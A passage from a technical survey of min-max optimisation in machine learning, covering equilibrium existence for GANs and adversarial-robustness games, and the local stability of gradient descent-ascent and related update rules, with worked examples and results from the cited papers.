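The proof uses a fixed-point theorem related to Brouwer's to show that there are two distributions that are best replies to each other. Linearity makes each set of best replies convex, which the theorem requires. Compactness ensures that best replies exist and that probability cannot escape to infinity along a sequence of distributions. Continuity ensures that a limit of pairs of mutual best replies is also such a pair.

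The theorem fails without compactness. Suppose each player names a number and the player with the higher number wins a point from the other. Whatever distribution one player uses, the other can name a number high enough to win almost every time, so there is no equilibrium. The theorem also fails without continuity. Sion and Wolfe constructed a game on the interval [0, 1] whose payoff jumps between −1, 0 and 1. The maximising player can guarantee no more than 1/3 on average, while the minimising player cannot hold the average below 3/7.

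The theorem's continuity condition is easier for neural networks to satisfy than the conditions for first-order Nash points, because it does not involve derivatives and so allows ReLU activations. Compactness requires a bound on the weights. Even with bounded weights, an equilibrium may mix infinitely many networks.

### Finite mixtures of generators

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, showed that a finite mixture is enough for an approximate equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than ε by deviating. They wrote the GAN objective as

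V = E[φ(D(s))] + E[φ(1 − D(G(z)))],

where φ is concave and takes values between −Δ and Δ. The choice φ(t) = t corresponds to the Wasserstein GAN, and a slightly modified logarithm, which stays bounded, corresponds to the original one. The discriminator has p weights, and its output changes at a limited rate with both its weights and its input. The generator networks must be able to concentrate their output near any chosen point.

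The first step of the proof finds the value of the game. A discriminator that always outputs ½ secures 2φ(½) whatever the generator does. The generator can hold V arbitrarily close to the same number with an infinite mixture, in which it draws a real sample at random and then uses a network that outputs almost exactly that sample. The mixture's output is so close to the real distribution that no discriminator of limited slope can exploit the difference.

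The second step replaces the infinite mixture with T networks drawn at random from an optimal one. For any fixed discriminator, the average payoff over the T networks exceeds its expected value by more than ε/2 with probability at most exp(−ε²T/2Δ²). To cover all discriminators at once, Arora and colleagues choose a finite grid of weight settings so fine that every discriminator behaves almost like one on the grid. The logarithm of the grid's size grows roughly in proportion to p, so the total probability of failure is below 1 when

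T = CΔ² p log(LL′L_φ p/ε)/ε².

Here C is a universal constant, L and L′ bound how fast the networks' outputs change with their weights and inputs, and L_φ does the same for φ. Some set of T networks therefore succeeds against every discriminator. An equal mixture of these networks, paired with the constant discriminator, is an ε-approximate equilibrium.

The bound is polynomial but very large. With a million weights, ε = 0.1 and every other constant set to 1, T is about 1.6 billion networks. The equilibrium also does not require the generator to have learned the data distribution. The infinite mixture in the first step copies real samples, so T networks drawn from it form a generator that repeats T memorised examples. Arora and colleagues prove separately that a discriminator with p weights cannot reliably distinguish a list of memorised examples from the full distribution once the list has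 roughly p log(p/ε)/ε² entries.

The third step combines the mixture into a single network, which turns the mixed equilibrium into a pure one. The network receives an extra Gaussian input, whose range is divided into T equally likely intervals. A small two-layer "selector" computes T numbers, where the i-th is 1 if the extra input lies in the i-th interval and 0 otherwise. All T generators process the ordinary noise in parallel. When a generator's selector number is 0, its output units also receive a large negative input, which makes their ReLU outputs zero. The last layer sums the generators' outputs, so only the selected generator contributes. The selector's numbers change continuously between intervals, but the transition zones can be narrow enough to have almost no effect on V.

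The combined generator is one layer deeper than the originals and has about p² log(p/ε)/ε² weights, or around 10¹⁵ in the numerical example. This result is consistent with the earlier examples of GANs without a pure equilibrium, because the construction enlarges the generator until the discriminator cannot distinguish its output from the data. A larger discriminator would need an even larger generator. Arora and colleagues left open whether pure equilibria exist for structured architectures used in practice, such as convolutional networks, because the selector does not fit into them.

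In practice, the MIX+GAN method trains small mixtures of up to about five generators and five discriminators, together with the probability of using each. On CIFAR-10 in 2017, a mixture of five raised the Inception score of a convolutional GAN from 7.16 to 7.72, while a single GAN about five times the size reached 7.34. The gain for a Wasserstein GAN was smaller, from 3.82 to 4.04. The comparison with the larger GAN suggests that mixing helped beyond adding capacity, but the theorem does not explain the gain because it requires far more than five networks.

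Arora and colleagues stress that existence also does not mean that training finds the equilibrium. In one of their examples, the data are three equally spaced points on a circle, and the generator places three points of its own, so it can match the data exactly. If the generated points start together and the players alternate best replies, the generated points stay together and jump from one data point to another forever.

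### Finite games and limited-capacity networks

Computers store weights with finite precision, so a given architecture has only finitely many possible networks. In *Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks*, Oliehoek, Savani and colleagues use this to treat a GAN as a finite zero-sum game. Von Neumann's minimax theorem then guarantees a mixed equilibrium, without separate assumptions about compactness or continuity.

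In this formulation, every local Nash equilibrium is also a global one. If any other network would do better against the opponent, even one with entirely different weights, a player can gain by moving a tiny amount of probability to it, which is only a small change to the distribution. Ordinary gradient training makes small changes to the weights instead, so it can get stuck where no nearby network is better.

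Oliehoek and colleagues search for an equilibrium with an algorithm called Parallel Nash Memory. It keeps a short list of generators and discriminators, evaluates every generator-discriminator pair, and uses linear programming to find the equilibrium of the resulting small matrix game. It then trains a new generator against the current mixture of discriminators, and a new discriminator against the current mixture of generators. If the new networks beat the mixtures, the algorithm adds them to the list and repeats the process. Otherwise it stops.

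The end point is a *resource-bounded Nash equilibrium*, where neither player can find an improvement with the computing effort it has available for one search. If every search comes within ε of the true best reply, the end point is an ε-approximate equilibrium of the full game. Gradient training of neural networks doesn't guarantee this, so the search may have missed an improvement, as with any estimated duality gap. In 2018 tests on two-dimensional data with 9 or 16 clusters, the method's mixtures covered every cluster, while ordinary GANs missed some. On one task the mixture had 1,463 weights in total, compared with 7,653 for the ordinary GAN. Oliehoek and colleagues did not test the method on images.

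*A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games* (2020) extends to both players the idea of folding a mixture into a single network. The payoff must be bilinear in the functions that the networks compute, but need not be convex or concave in their weights. The proof first finds an equilibrium among all weighted averages of the available networks. It then approximates each player's average with a combination of a few networks and builds one larger network that computes that combination. Unlike the theorem of Arora and colleagues, the argument does not require the generator to be able to fool every discriminator.

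The result is a pair of ordinary networks, which is more convenient than a distribution over networks. But the equilibrium holds only among averages of the smaller networks, so a player may still gain by switching to a large network that is not such an average.

### The classifier against the attacker

In robust classification, one player chooses a classifier and the other moves each input by a distance of at most r. The payoff is usually the error rate after the attack. Three analyses of this game appear to disagree about whether it has a pure equilibrium because they make different assumptions about the players.

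In a one-dimensional example, two equally common classes, labelled +1 and −1, follow the normal distributions N(1, 1) and N(−1, 1), and the attacker can move each point by up to ½. A classifier that labels positive inputs +1 and negative inputs −1 has an error rate of about 16 per cent without an attack. A best response for the attacker is to shift every point by ½ towards the other class, which raises the error rate to 31 per cent. Zero is still the best boundary between the shifted classes. Neither player can gain by changing strategy, so this is a pure Nash equilibrium.

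In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) considered such equilibria pathological, because the attacker moves points even where doing so cannot change the classifier's output. They therefore penalised the attacker by λ times either the share of points moved or the average distance moved, with λ between 0 and 1. They proved that the game has no pure equilibrium under either penalty when the classifier can be the sign of any continuous function.

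The same example shows why. When the attacker is penalised for moving points, it moves only the points it can push across the boundary. If the penalty is per point, it moves the +1 points between 0 and ½ to the negative side, and the −1 points between −½ and 0 to the positive side. Every point now between 0 and ½ belongs to class −1, and every point between −½ and 0 belongs to class +1. The classifier can swap its answers in these two strips and reduce its error rate from 31 to about 7 per cent. But the swap creates new boundaries at −½ and ½, and an attacker that responds to them can raise the error rate to 50 per cent.

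Pinot and colleagues proved that no deterministic classifier is a best reply to its own worst attack. They concluded that no deterministic classifier can withstand every attack, which is a broader claim than the theorem supports. Some deterministic classifier may still have the lowest worst-case error of all deterministic classifiers.

They also proved that a mixture can always improve on a deterministic classifier h₁ in their game. The mixture uses h₁ with probability α and otherwise uses h₂, the best reply to the attack on h₁. If α is greater than both λ and 1 − λ, an attack that fools only h₂ lowers the attacker's payoff, so adding h₂ creates no new profitable attacks. In the example, with λ = ½ and α = ¾, mixing lowers the attacker's payoff from about 0.23 to 0.17.

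In 2020 experiments on CIFAR-10, a mixture built on this principle kept 55 per cent accuracy against a projected-gradient attack adapted to mixtures, while a single adversarially trained network kept 42 per cent. A stronger attack could lower both figures.

### When randomising the classifier helps

In *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) removed the penalty for attacking and allowed both players to randomise. The classifier chooses a probability distribution over its weights, and the attacker may perturb the same input in different ways at random, within the allowed range.

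Glicksberg's theorem does not apply directly, because the error of a single prediction jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary. Meunier and colleagues instead require the loss to be bounded and to take the higher value wherever it jumps as the input varies. The error rate of a continuous network meets this condition if points exactly on the boundary count as errors. The value of the game is then the same whichever player moves first. The attacker has an exactly optimal strategy, and the classifier can get arbitrarily close to optimal, so approximate mixed equilibria exist.

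An exact equilibrium exists if the set of weights is also compact and the loss takes the lower value wherever it jumps as the weights vary. Counting boundary points as errors generally violates the second condition. A finite list of classifiers avoids the problem.

Their opening example places all of class −1 at 0 and splits class +1 equally between −1 and 1, with an attacker that can move points by up to 1. One classifier answers +1 only below −½, and the other only above ½. An attacker who knows which classifier is in use can make it misclassify every point. Choosing between the two at random reduces the error rate to ¾, because the attacker must guess which way to move the points at 0. If the attacker also chooses that direction by coin flip, neither player can gain by switching, provided that these two classifiers are the only ones available.

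With more options, the classifier can always answer −1, which gives an error rate of ½ under any attack. The attacker can guarantee the same rate by moving all of class +1 to 0, where no classifier can distinguish the two classes. These two strategies form a pure equilibrium, and its classifier is better than the random mixture.

Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, proved that the game has a pure equilibrium when there are two classes, inputs lie in ordinary d-dimensional space, attacking carries no penalty, and the classifier may assign any measurable region to class +1. In more general spaces, they proved only that an approximate equilibrium exists. When the classes are equally common, the error rate at equilibrium is ½(1 − D), where D is the smallest share of the data left unmatched when points are paired with points of the other class at most 2r away. The attacker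 can move each point by up to r, so it can move both points of a pair to their midpoint, where the classifier cannot tell them apart.

In this setting, randomising the classifier cannot lower the best achievable error rate under attack. Let q(s) be the probability that a randomised classifier answers +1 at input s. For each threshold t between 0 and 1, define a deterministic classifier that answers +1 exactly where q(s) > t. The randomised classifier's error rate under attack is the average of the deterministic classifiers' error rates over all t, so at least one deterministic classifier does no worse than the randomised one. In the example of Meunier and colleagues, thresholds below ½ give a classifier that is always wrong under attack, with error rate 1, and higher thresholds give the one that always answers −1, with error rate ½. The randomised classifier's error rate is the average of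 these, ¾.

The calculation requires two classes, free attacks and access to every classifier that a threshold can produce. These conditions account for most of the apparent disagreement:

| Analysis | Classifiers | Attacker | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinot and colleagues | sign of any continuous function | pays for each point moved, or for distance | no pure equilibrium |
| Meunier and colleagues | distributions over a given family | free within its reach; may randomise | approximate mixed equilibrium; exact under extra conditions |
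| Pydi and Jog | any measurable region, two classes | free within its reach; may split a class's probability | pure equilibrium |

Standard adversarial training does not penalise the attacker, so the theorem of Pinot and colleagues does not directly apply to it. But a given network architecture cannot produce every decision region, and Pydi and Jog leave open whether their equilibrium results extend beyond two classes. For trained networks, the result of Meunier and colleagues is therefore the safest to rely on, and mixing classifiers may help.

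Choosing the best probabilities for a fixed list of classifiers is a convex problem, but each step of solving it needs a near-optimal attack on the current mixture, which is usually NP-hard to compute. Meunier and colleagues (2021) also trained the classifiers themselves, using small mixtures of image networks on CIFAR-10. These mixtures improved accuracy under attack by a little more than one percentage point over standard adversarial training, and training two networks took about four times as long as training one. *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) notes that many general algorithms for mixed equilibria do not apply to this game because they assume that the players' choices have no boundary, whereas the attacker must stay within an allowed distance.

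### A robust equilibrium that alternating training misses

A natural training method may fail to reach even a pure equilibrium with a robust classifier. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) proved this for linear classifiers in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*. The label c is 1 or −1. Given c, feature i has mean cμ_i and is independent of the other features. The attacker can shift each feature by up to r. Feature i is *non-robust* if |μ_i| ≤ r, which means the attacker can cancel or reverse its average connection with the label. The classifier minimises the hinge loss, which penalises wrong or insufficiently confident answers, plus a penalty on large weights.

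Balcan and colleagues model adversarial training as alternating best replies. The attacker finds the worst perturbation for the current classifier, and the classifier then trains fully on the perturbed data. For example, suppose a non-robust feature has mean μ_i = 0.01 for class 1 and the attacker can shift it by r = 0.02. If the feature's weight is positive, the attacker shifts the mean to −0.01, and the classifier's best reply cannot give the feature a positive weight. If the weight becomes negative, the attacker shifts the mean to 0.03 instead, and the weight cannot stay negative. With enough non-robust features, sufficiently strong regularisation and r more than twice each non-robust feature's mean, the classifier keeps relying on these features and its weights never converge.

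The game nevertheless has a pure equilibrium. The attacker shifts each non-robust feature by its mean, so that the feature's average no longer depends on the label, and shifts each robust feature by the full r. The classifier then does best by giving every non-robust feature zero weight. Once those weights are zero, the attacker cannot gain by shifting the features further. Balcan and colleagues prove that every equilibrium of the game has this classifier.

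A different training method does find a robust classifier. The worst attack on a linear classifier has a simple formula, so one can substitute it into the loss and minimise the result directly. A weight w_i on a non-robust feature improves the average margin by at most |μ_i w_i|, but the attack reduces the margin by r|w_i|, so the best value of w_i is zero. This method accounts for the attacker's response to the weights instead of training against a fixed attack.

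Balcan and colleagues compared the two methods on synthetic data with one robust feature, which predicted the label 70 per cent of the time, and about 2,000 non-robust ones. Alternating training had 100 per cent accuracy on clean data but zero under attack, while direct minimisation had 70 per cent on both. When they trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten zeros from ones, direct minimisation had about 80 per cent accuracy under attack after ten rounds, compared with 20 per cent for alternating training.

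The size of this gap depended on how far the classifier trained before the attacker responded. Those results used five gradient steps per round. With one step, the two methods had similar accuracy under attack, but two steps lowered the accuracy of alternating training by about 10 percentage points, and three steps by almost 20. The theory explains this difference, because one gradient step against a fresh worst-case attack also moves down the worst-case loss, while later steps train the classifier against an outdated attack. Adversarial training of deep networks usually computes a fresh attack before each step, so the theorem does not show that it must fail in the same way.

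*Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) likewise cautions that equilibrium results for adversarial training rest on toy models, such as linear classifiers and Gaussian features. But it finds a parallel in deep networks called robust overfitting, where accuracy under attack on new data falls late in training. It attributes this fall to non-robust features that the classifier wrongly memorises after the learning rate drops.

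## Which fixed points attract gradient training: evidence from linearisation

Near a fixed point, the outcome of training depends mainly on the second derivatives of f and on the timescale ratio τ. The gradients there are almost linear in the players' positions, so the training dynamics are almost linear too, and linear dynamics can be solved exactly.

### The Jacobian test

Take a point inside the allowed sets where both gradients are zero, and let dx and dy be small displacements from it. To first order, the gradients at the displaced point are

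∇_x f ≈ f_xx dx + f_xy dy and ∇_y f ≈ f_yx dx + f_yy dy.

Putting these into the GDA flow gives a linear system for the displacement u = (dx, dy):

du/dt = J u, with J = [ −f_xx, −f_xy ; τ f_yx, τ f_yy ].

The semicolon separates the two rows. J is the *Jacobian* of the flow, the matrix of first derivatives of the players' velocities.

Over a time t, the linearised flow multiplies a displacement along an eigenvector of J by e^(λt), where λ = σ + iω is the eigenvalue. The real part σ sets how fast the displacement grows or shrinks, and ω sets how fast it rotates. The point is asymptotically stable if every σ is negative, because all small displacements then shrink to zero, but some displacements grow if any σ is positive. By the Hartman–Grobman theorem, the true flow behaves like its linear approximation near the point, provided that no real part is exactly zero.

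When each player has a single variable, J has two eigenvalues. Their sum is the trace, τf_yy − f_xx, and their product is the determinant, τ(f_xy² − f_xx f_yy). Both real parts are negative exactly when the trace is negative and the determinant is positive.

The pursuit game f = (x − y)² is a case where the test is inconclusive. At any point with x = y the determinant is zero, so one eigenvalue is 0 and the other is 2τ − 2. The zero eigenvalue corresponds to both players moving together along the line x = y, where every point is fixed. If τ is below 1, the pursuer is faster and closes the gap, but where the players stop on the line depends on where they started. No point on the line is asymptotically stable.

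### From the flow to real training steps

Simultaneous GDA with step size h multiplies the displacement by I + hJ at each step, where I is the identity matrix. Each eigenvalue λ of J becomes 1 + hλ, and the displacement shrinks if this number has modulus below 1. Since

|1 + hλ|² = 1 + 2hσ + h²(σ² + ω²),

the condition for convergence is

h < −2σ/(σ² + ω²) for every eigenvalue.

Fiez and Ratliff (2020), in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*, state this limit for GDA with any timescale ratio.

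Rotation can make the step-size limit very small. An eigenvalue of −0.01 allows any step size below 200, but −0.01 + i allows only steps below about 0.02. Even at the best step size for the second eigenvalue, the distance to the fixed point takes about 14,000 steps to halve. This problem does not arise in ordinary minimisation, where J is symmetric and so has real eigenvalues.

If σ = 0 and ω is not zero, |1 + hλ|² = 1 + h²ω², which exceeds 1 for every positive h. No step size therefore gives stability when the eigenvalues are purely imaginary, which is why the iterates spiral outward in f = xy. Changing τ does not help, because f_xx and f_yy are both zero in that game, so the trace stays at zero.

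### Two games in which τ decides the outcome

The origin of f = −x² + 5xy − y² is, as shown earlier, a strict local minimax point but not a local Nash equilibrium. Here

J = [ 2, −5 ; 5τ, −2τ ],

with trace 2 − 2τ and determinant 21τ. The determinant is always positive, so the origin attracts the flow exactly when τ > 1.

When y = 0, x moves away from zero at rate 2. But y moves towards its best reply, 5x/2, and once y reaches it, the velocity of x is 2x − 5(5x/2) = −10.5x, which points back to the origin. The maximising player must respond fast enough to pull x back, and at τ = 1 the outward and inward effects balance exactly.

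The choice of τ also affects the speed of convergence:

| τ | Eigenvalues of J | Largest safe h | Steps to halve the distance at the best h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±4.58i | none | never |
| 1.1 | −0.1 ± 4.81i | 0.009 | about 3,200 |
| 2 | −1 ± 6.40i | 0.048 | about 58 |
| 10 | −9 ± 11.36i | 0.086 | about 3 |
| 100 | −11.2 and −187 | 0.011 | about 6 |
| 1,000 | −10.6 and −1,987 | 0.001 | about 65 |

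Just above the threshold, rotation dominates and convergence is very slow. At very large τ, the maximising player's steps are so long that h must shrink to keep them stable, which slows the minimising player. The best ratio lies in between. Above τ ≈ 23, both eigenvalues are real and rotation disappears. Fiez and Ratliff expect rotation to disappear at large τ in general, and suggest that this may help explain why momentum works in GAN training when the discriminator learns faster than the generator.

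In the second game, f = 1.5x² + 2xy + 0.5y², the maximising player is at its own worst point. With x at 0, f is 0.5y², so y would gain by moving in either direction. Yet

J = [ −3, −2 ; 2τ, τ ]

has trace τ − 3 and determinant τ, so the origin attracts for every τ below 3. With equal learning rates both eigenvalues are −1, and training converges without any oscillation to suggest that something is wrong.

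Here the minimising player's response keeps y near zero. If y moves away from zero, x moves towards its best reply, −2y/3. At that reply, the slope of f in y is 2x + y = −y/3, so gradient ascent moves y back towards zero. The origin would be a sensible solution if the maximising player moved first and the minimising player replied, because f would then equal −y²/6, which is largest at y = 0. But in GANs and adversarial training the minimising player moves first, so if training converged to such a point, the discriminator or attacker could easily do better.

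Reversing the order of play does not account for every attractor. Jin and colleagues combine two games of this kind into one with four variables,

f = x₁² + 2x₁y₁ + ½y₁² − ½x₂² + 2x₂y₂ − y₂².

At the origin, y₁ and x₂ are both at their worst values, so the origin is not a solution under either order of play. It still attracts GDA when τ is between ½ and 2, a range that includes equal learning rates. Fiez and Ratliff embed the same game, up to scale, in a polynomial that also has strict local Nash equilibria elsewhere. GDA with equal learning rates can therefore settle at a point that is not a solution even when the game has such equilibria.

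### Which points attract in general

Strict local Nash equilibria attract in every zero-sum game, whatever the value of τ. To see why, measure the displacement by |dx|² + |dy|²/τ. Along the linearised flow this quantity changes at the rate

−2 dx·f_xx dx + 2 dy·f_yy dy.

The terms involving f_xy cancel because each player's gain is the other's loss. At a strict local Nash equilibrium, f_xx is positive definite and f_yy is negative definite, so both remaining terms reduce the displacement. The interaction between the players may cause rotation, and so require smaller steps, but it cannot push them away from the equilibrium.

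Mourrat (2026), in *PL Conditions Do Not Guarantee Convergence of Gradient Descent-Ascent Dynamics*, applies this argument to games with a two-sided PL condition. Under this condition, each player's squared gradient bounds the gap between its payoff and the best it can reach against the opponent's current choice. For players with one variable each in [−1, 1], Mourrat shows that the condition forces f to curve upwards in x and downwards in y at an interior fixed point, except in trivial cases. The flow therefore converges from nearby starts but, as the title indicates, not necessarily from distant ones.

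The cancellation depends on the game being zero-sum. *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry, 2018) shows that a strict local Nash equilibrium can repel gradient training in other games. For example, if both players minimise x²/2 + 2xy + y²/2, neither can gain by moving away from the origin while the other stays there. But the Jacobian of the training dynamics has eigenvalues −3 and 1, and the positive eigenvalue makes the players drift away from the origin in opposite directions. The popular non-saturating GAN is not zero-sum, so its local Nash equilibria need not attract gradient training.

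Mazumdar and colleagues also show that attractors other than Nash equilibria are not rare accidents. In the family

f = (a/2)x² + bxy + (c/2)y²,

the maximising player is at its worst point at the origin whenever c > 0. With equal learning rates, the origin still attracts if a > c and b² > ac. These are strict inequalities, so small changes to a, b and c leave the attractor in place. The game with threshold 3 is the case a = 3, b = 2, c = 1.

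Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *The Limit Points of (Optimistic) Gradient Descent in Min-Max Optimization*, compare GDA with *optimistic* GDA, which also uses the previous gradient:

x_new = x − 2h ∇_x f(current) + h ∇_x f(previous),

with the signs reversed for y. The rule adds the latest change in the gradient to the current gradient, as a forecast of the next one. For equal learning rates and small enough steps, Daskalakis and Panageas prove that

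local Nash equilibria ⊂ stable points of GDA ⊂ stable points of optimistic GDA,

and that both inclusions can be strict. The proof assumes that f is twice differentiable and that its gradient changes at a bounded rate L. The left-hand inclusion also requires that no eigenvalue of J has a zero real part, which holds automatically at a strict local Nash equilibrium. The equilibrium of f = xy violates this condition.

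The right-hand inclusion comes from a formula that links the two rules. Each eigenvalue λ of J gives two eigenvalues μ of optimistic GDA, the roots of

μ² − (1 + 2hλ)μ + hλ = 0.

For f = xy with h = 0.1, the larger roots have modulus about 0.995, so the distance from the equilibrium halves roughly every 137 steps. This is about as fast as the extragradient method.

The same damping also makes bad points attractive. In f = ½x² + 4xy + ½y², the maximising player is again at its worst point at the origin. The eigenvalues of J are purely imaginary, so GDA spirals away from the origin, while optimistic GDA converges to it. As the step size tends to zero, the only extra points that optimistic GDA can stabilise are those like this one, where some eigenvalue has zero real part. At a fixed step size, it can also stabilise points whose eigenvalues have small positive real parts.

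Small experiments from 2018 show that either GDA or optimistic GDA can reach an equilibrium more often, depending on the objective. Daskalakis and Panageas ran both from 10,000 random starts on a two-variable polynomial with one attracting local Nash equilibrium. GDA reached the equilibrium from 78 per cent of starts and optimistic GDA from 35 per cent. GDA ended at points that were not local Nash equilibria from 19 per cent of starts and optimistic GDA from 55 per cent. On a ten-variable polynomial with a planted equilibrium, optimistic GDA reached the equilibrium from 87 per cent of starts and GDA from 79 per cent.

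### Why random starts avoid unstable points

A trajectory can converge to an unstable point if it starts in exactly the right place. In f = −x² + y², for example, training reaches the origin only if both players begin there. Daskalakis and Panageas prove that such starting points have zero total volume for GDA with steps below 1/L, even if the unstable points form a continuum. They prove the same for optimistic GDA, also assuming that the full matrix of second derivatives of f is invertible everywhere.

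The proof relies on the stable manifold theorem. Near an unstable point, all trajectories that converge to it lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the full space, because trajectories are pushed away from the point in at least one direction. This surface has zero volume. When the step size is below 1/L, the GDA update is locally invertible, so tracing the surface back through earlier steps gives only sets of zero volume, and the set of all starting points that eventually land on the surface also has zero volume.

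Mazumdar and colleagues extend this result to players with different learning rates and to noisy gradients whose errors average to zero. Their version covers *strict saddle points*, where some eigenvalues of J have positive real parts and others have negative real parts.

If GDA converges from a random start, the limit is therefore almost certainly not a linearly unstable point, so the list of attractors is a good guide to where training can stop. But the theorem does not show that training converges, since the players may cycle instead. It also does not bound how long training can stay near an unstable point before leaving.

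### How large the timescale ratio must be

Raising τ separates the eigenvalues of J into a fast group and a slow group. In the limit, the fast eigenvalues are τ times the eigenvalues of f_yy, and the slow ones approach the eigenvalues of

−(f_xx − f_xy f_yy⁻¹ f_yx).

All of them are negative exactly when the point passes the second-derivative test for a strict local minimax point. The value in the last row of the table, −10.6, is already close to its limit of −10.5.

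Jin and colleagues proved this in 2019. As τ tends to infinity, every strict local minimax point becomes an attractor, and every other attractor disappears unless f_yy is degenerate there (has a zero eigenvalue). The unequal learning rates give the maximising player time to find its best local reply, so the minimising player effectively trains against that reply.

No fixed value of τ works for every game. Jin and colleagues consider f = −x² + 2√ε xy − (ε/2)y², whose origin is a strict local minimax point for every ε > 0. The trace of its Jacobian is 2 − τε, so the origin attracts only when τ exceeds 2/ε. As ε shrinks, the maximising player's curvature weakens, so its learning rate has to rise.

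Fiez and Ratliff proved in 2020 that a finite ratio is enough in any one game. If f_yy and f_xx − f_xy f_yy⁻¹ f_yx are both invertible at a fixed point, the point attracts at every ratio above some finite threshold τ* if and only if it is a strict local minimax point. For a strict local Nash equilibrium, the threshold is zero. If the game has finitely many strict local minimax points, they all attract at ratios above the largest of their thresholds. Large enough finite ratios also make the other non-degenerate fixed points unstable.

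To find the threshold τ*, Fiez and Ratliff look for values of τ at which stability can change. The eigenvalues of J move continuously with τ, so one of them must reach the imaginary axis before its real part changes sign. The invertibility conditions rule out a crossing at zero, so a crossing must involve a pair iω and −iω, which sum to zero. Fiez and Ratliff therefore build a larger matrix whose eigenvalues are the sums of pairs of eigenvalues of J. Its determinant is a polynomial in τ, and τ* is the largest positive root, or zero if there is none. In the two-variable example the only relevant sum is the trace, 2 − 2τ, which gives τ* = 1.

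This recipe is exact but impractical for neural networks. It requires the second derivatives at the fixed point before training has found that point. It also requires solving an eigenvalue problem whose matrix has nm rows, where n and m are the two players' numbers of variables, so two networks with a million weights each give a trillion rows. The theorem guarantees that a suitable ratio exists, but in practice people must still choose it by trial and error.

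The same analysis covers noisy gradients. If the step sizes sum to infinity but their squares have a finite sum, and the noise has zero mean and bounded variance, training converges locally to the strict local minimax point with probability 1 whenever τ is above τ*. Earlier results of this type required the ratio τ to grow without limit during training, which Fiez and Ratliff say tends to stall progress in practice.

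All these results are local. Fiez and Ratliff acknowledge that the region from which training converges could be arbitrarily small, and that cycles may survive at any τ chosen according to their theorem.

### When the second derivatives are degenerate

The invertibility of f_yy matters more than it may seem. Consider the origin of

f = x²/2 + xy + y⁴.

With x fixed at 0, y⁴ is lowest at y = 0, so the origin is the maximising player's worst point and not a local minimax point. But f_yy is zero there, and the Jacobian [ −1, −1 ; τ, 0 ] has trace −1 and determinant τ. The origin therefore attracts for every τ, and changing the learning rates cannot prevent this.

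Fiez and Ratliff state their instability theorem for any point that attracts at τ = 1 but is not a strict local minimax point. This example shows that the theorem also needs f_yy to be invertible, a condition their proof uses.

In almost every smooth zero-sum game, all local Nash equilibria are strict, and a corresponding result holds for local minimax points. Degeneracy is therefore exceptional among smooth games in general, but this need not hold for games between neural networks, which are a special subset. In a ReLU network, multiplying the weights into a unit by any positive factor and dividing the weights out of it by the same factor leaves the network's output unchanged. Each fixed point therefore belongs to a continuous family of equivalent ones, and J has a zero eigenvalue in that direction.

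Movement along such a family is harmless because it does not change what the network computes. A proof for real networks would have to distinguish these directions from flat directions like the one in the example. The theorems above do not make this distinction, so their relevance to trained networks rests on analogy or on experiments on how τ affects training.

### Methods that change which points attract

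Another approach is to change the update rule so that it has the desired attractors. Jin and colleagues credit Adolphs and colleagues (2018) and Mazumdar, Jordan and Sastry (2019) with methods whose stable fixed points are exactly the local Nash equilibria, under suitable non-degeneracy conditions. Both methods use second derivatives.

The method of Mazumdar, Jordan and Sastry, *local symplectic surgery*, removes the interaction between the players near a fixed point. Let v be the vector of GDA velocities with τ = 1, and J its Jacobian. In simplified form, the method replaces v with

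v + Jᵀ J⁻¹ v,

where Jᵀ is the transpose of J. Close to a fixed point v is approximately Ju, so the new velocity is (J + Jᵀ)u. The blocks containing f_xy cancel, which leaves

dx/dt = −2 f_xx dx and dy/dt = 2 f_yy dy.

Each player's linearised update now depends only on its own curvature. The point attracts if f_xx is positive definite and f_yy is negative definite, and repels if f_xx has a negative eigenvalue or f_yy has a positive one. The Jacobian's eigenvalues are also real, so nearby trajectories do not rotate around the point.

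The correction requires solving a linear system with one unknown for every weight in both networks. Iterative solvers avoid storing J by repeatedly computing its product with a vector, but each product takes about as much computation as a few gradient evaluations. J may also be singular away from the fixed point, so the full method adds a regularising term. Without that term, the correction for f = xy cancels the gradient everywhere and neither player moves.

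The method also has no suitable point to find when a game has no local Nash equilibrium. In a GAN that can match its data, every generator does equally well against the equilibrium's constant discriminator, so f_xx is zero at that equilibrium and the corrected dynamics give the generator no first-order pull towards it.

*Follow-the-ridge*, a method by Wang, Zhang and Ba (2019), aims at local minimax points instead. The "ridge" is the set of points where y is a local best reply to x. When x moves by dx, the best reply moves by −f_yy⁻¹ f_yx dx. GDA leaves y to catch up on its own, while follow-the-ridge adds this shift to y's update:

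dx/dt = −∇_x f and dy/dt = τ ∇_y f + f_yy⁻¹ f_yx ∇_x f.

Let w = ∇_y f, which measures how far the players are from the ridge. Near a fixed point, the rate of change of w is f_yx dx/dt + f_yy dy/dt. The added term cancels the effect of x's movement, and only dw/dt = τ f_yy w remains. The players therefore return to the ridge if f_yy is negative definite. Once on it, x moves according to

dx/dt = −(f_xx − f_xy f_yy⁻¹ f_yx) dx,

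where dx on the right is the displacement of x from the fixed point. The eigenvalues are those that GDA approaches only as τ tends to infinity, but follow-the-ridge has them at every τ. All of them are real, and all are negative exactly at a strict local minimax point.

The two methods treat the worked examples as follows:

| Update rule | −x² + 5xy − y² (origin is local minimax, not Nash) | 1.5x² + 2xy + 0.5y² (origin is neither) |
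|---|---|---|
| GDA | attracts if τ > 1 | attracts if τ < 3 |
| Local symplectic surgery | never attracts | never attracts |
| Follow-the-ridge | attracts for every τ | never attracts |

Follow-the-ridge requires solving a linear system only in the maximising player's variables, which takes less computation than solving one in both players' variables. But f_yy must be invertible. If it has an eigenvalue close to zero, the correction can be very large, and small errors in estimating the gradients become large errors in y. This could realistically happen with a discriminator that has many redundant weights.

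### Can gradients alone find only local minimax points?

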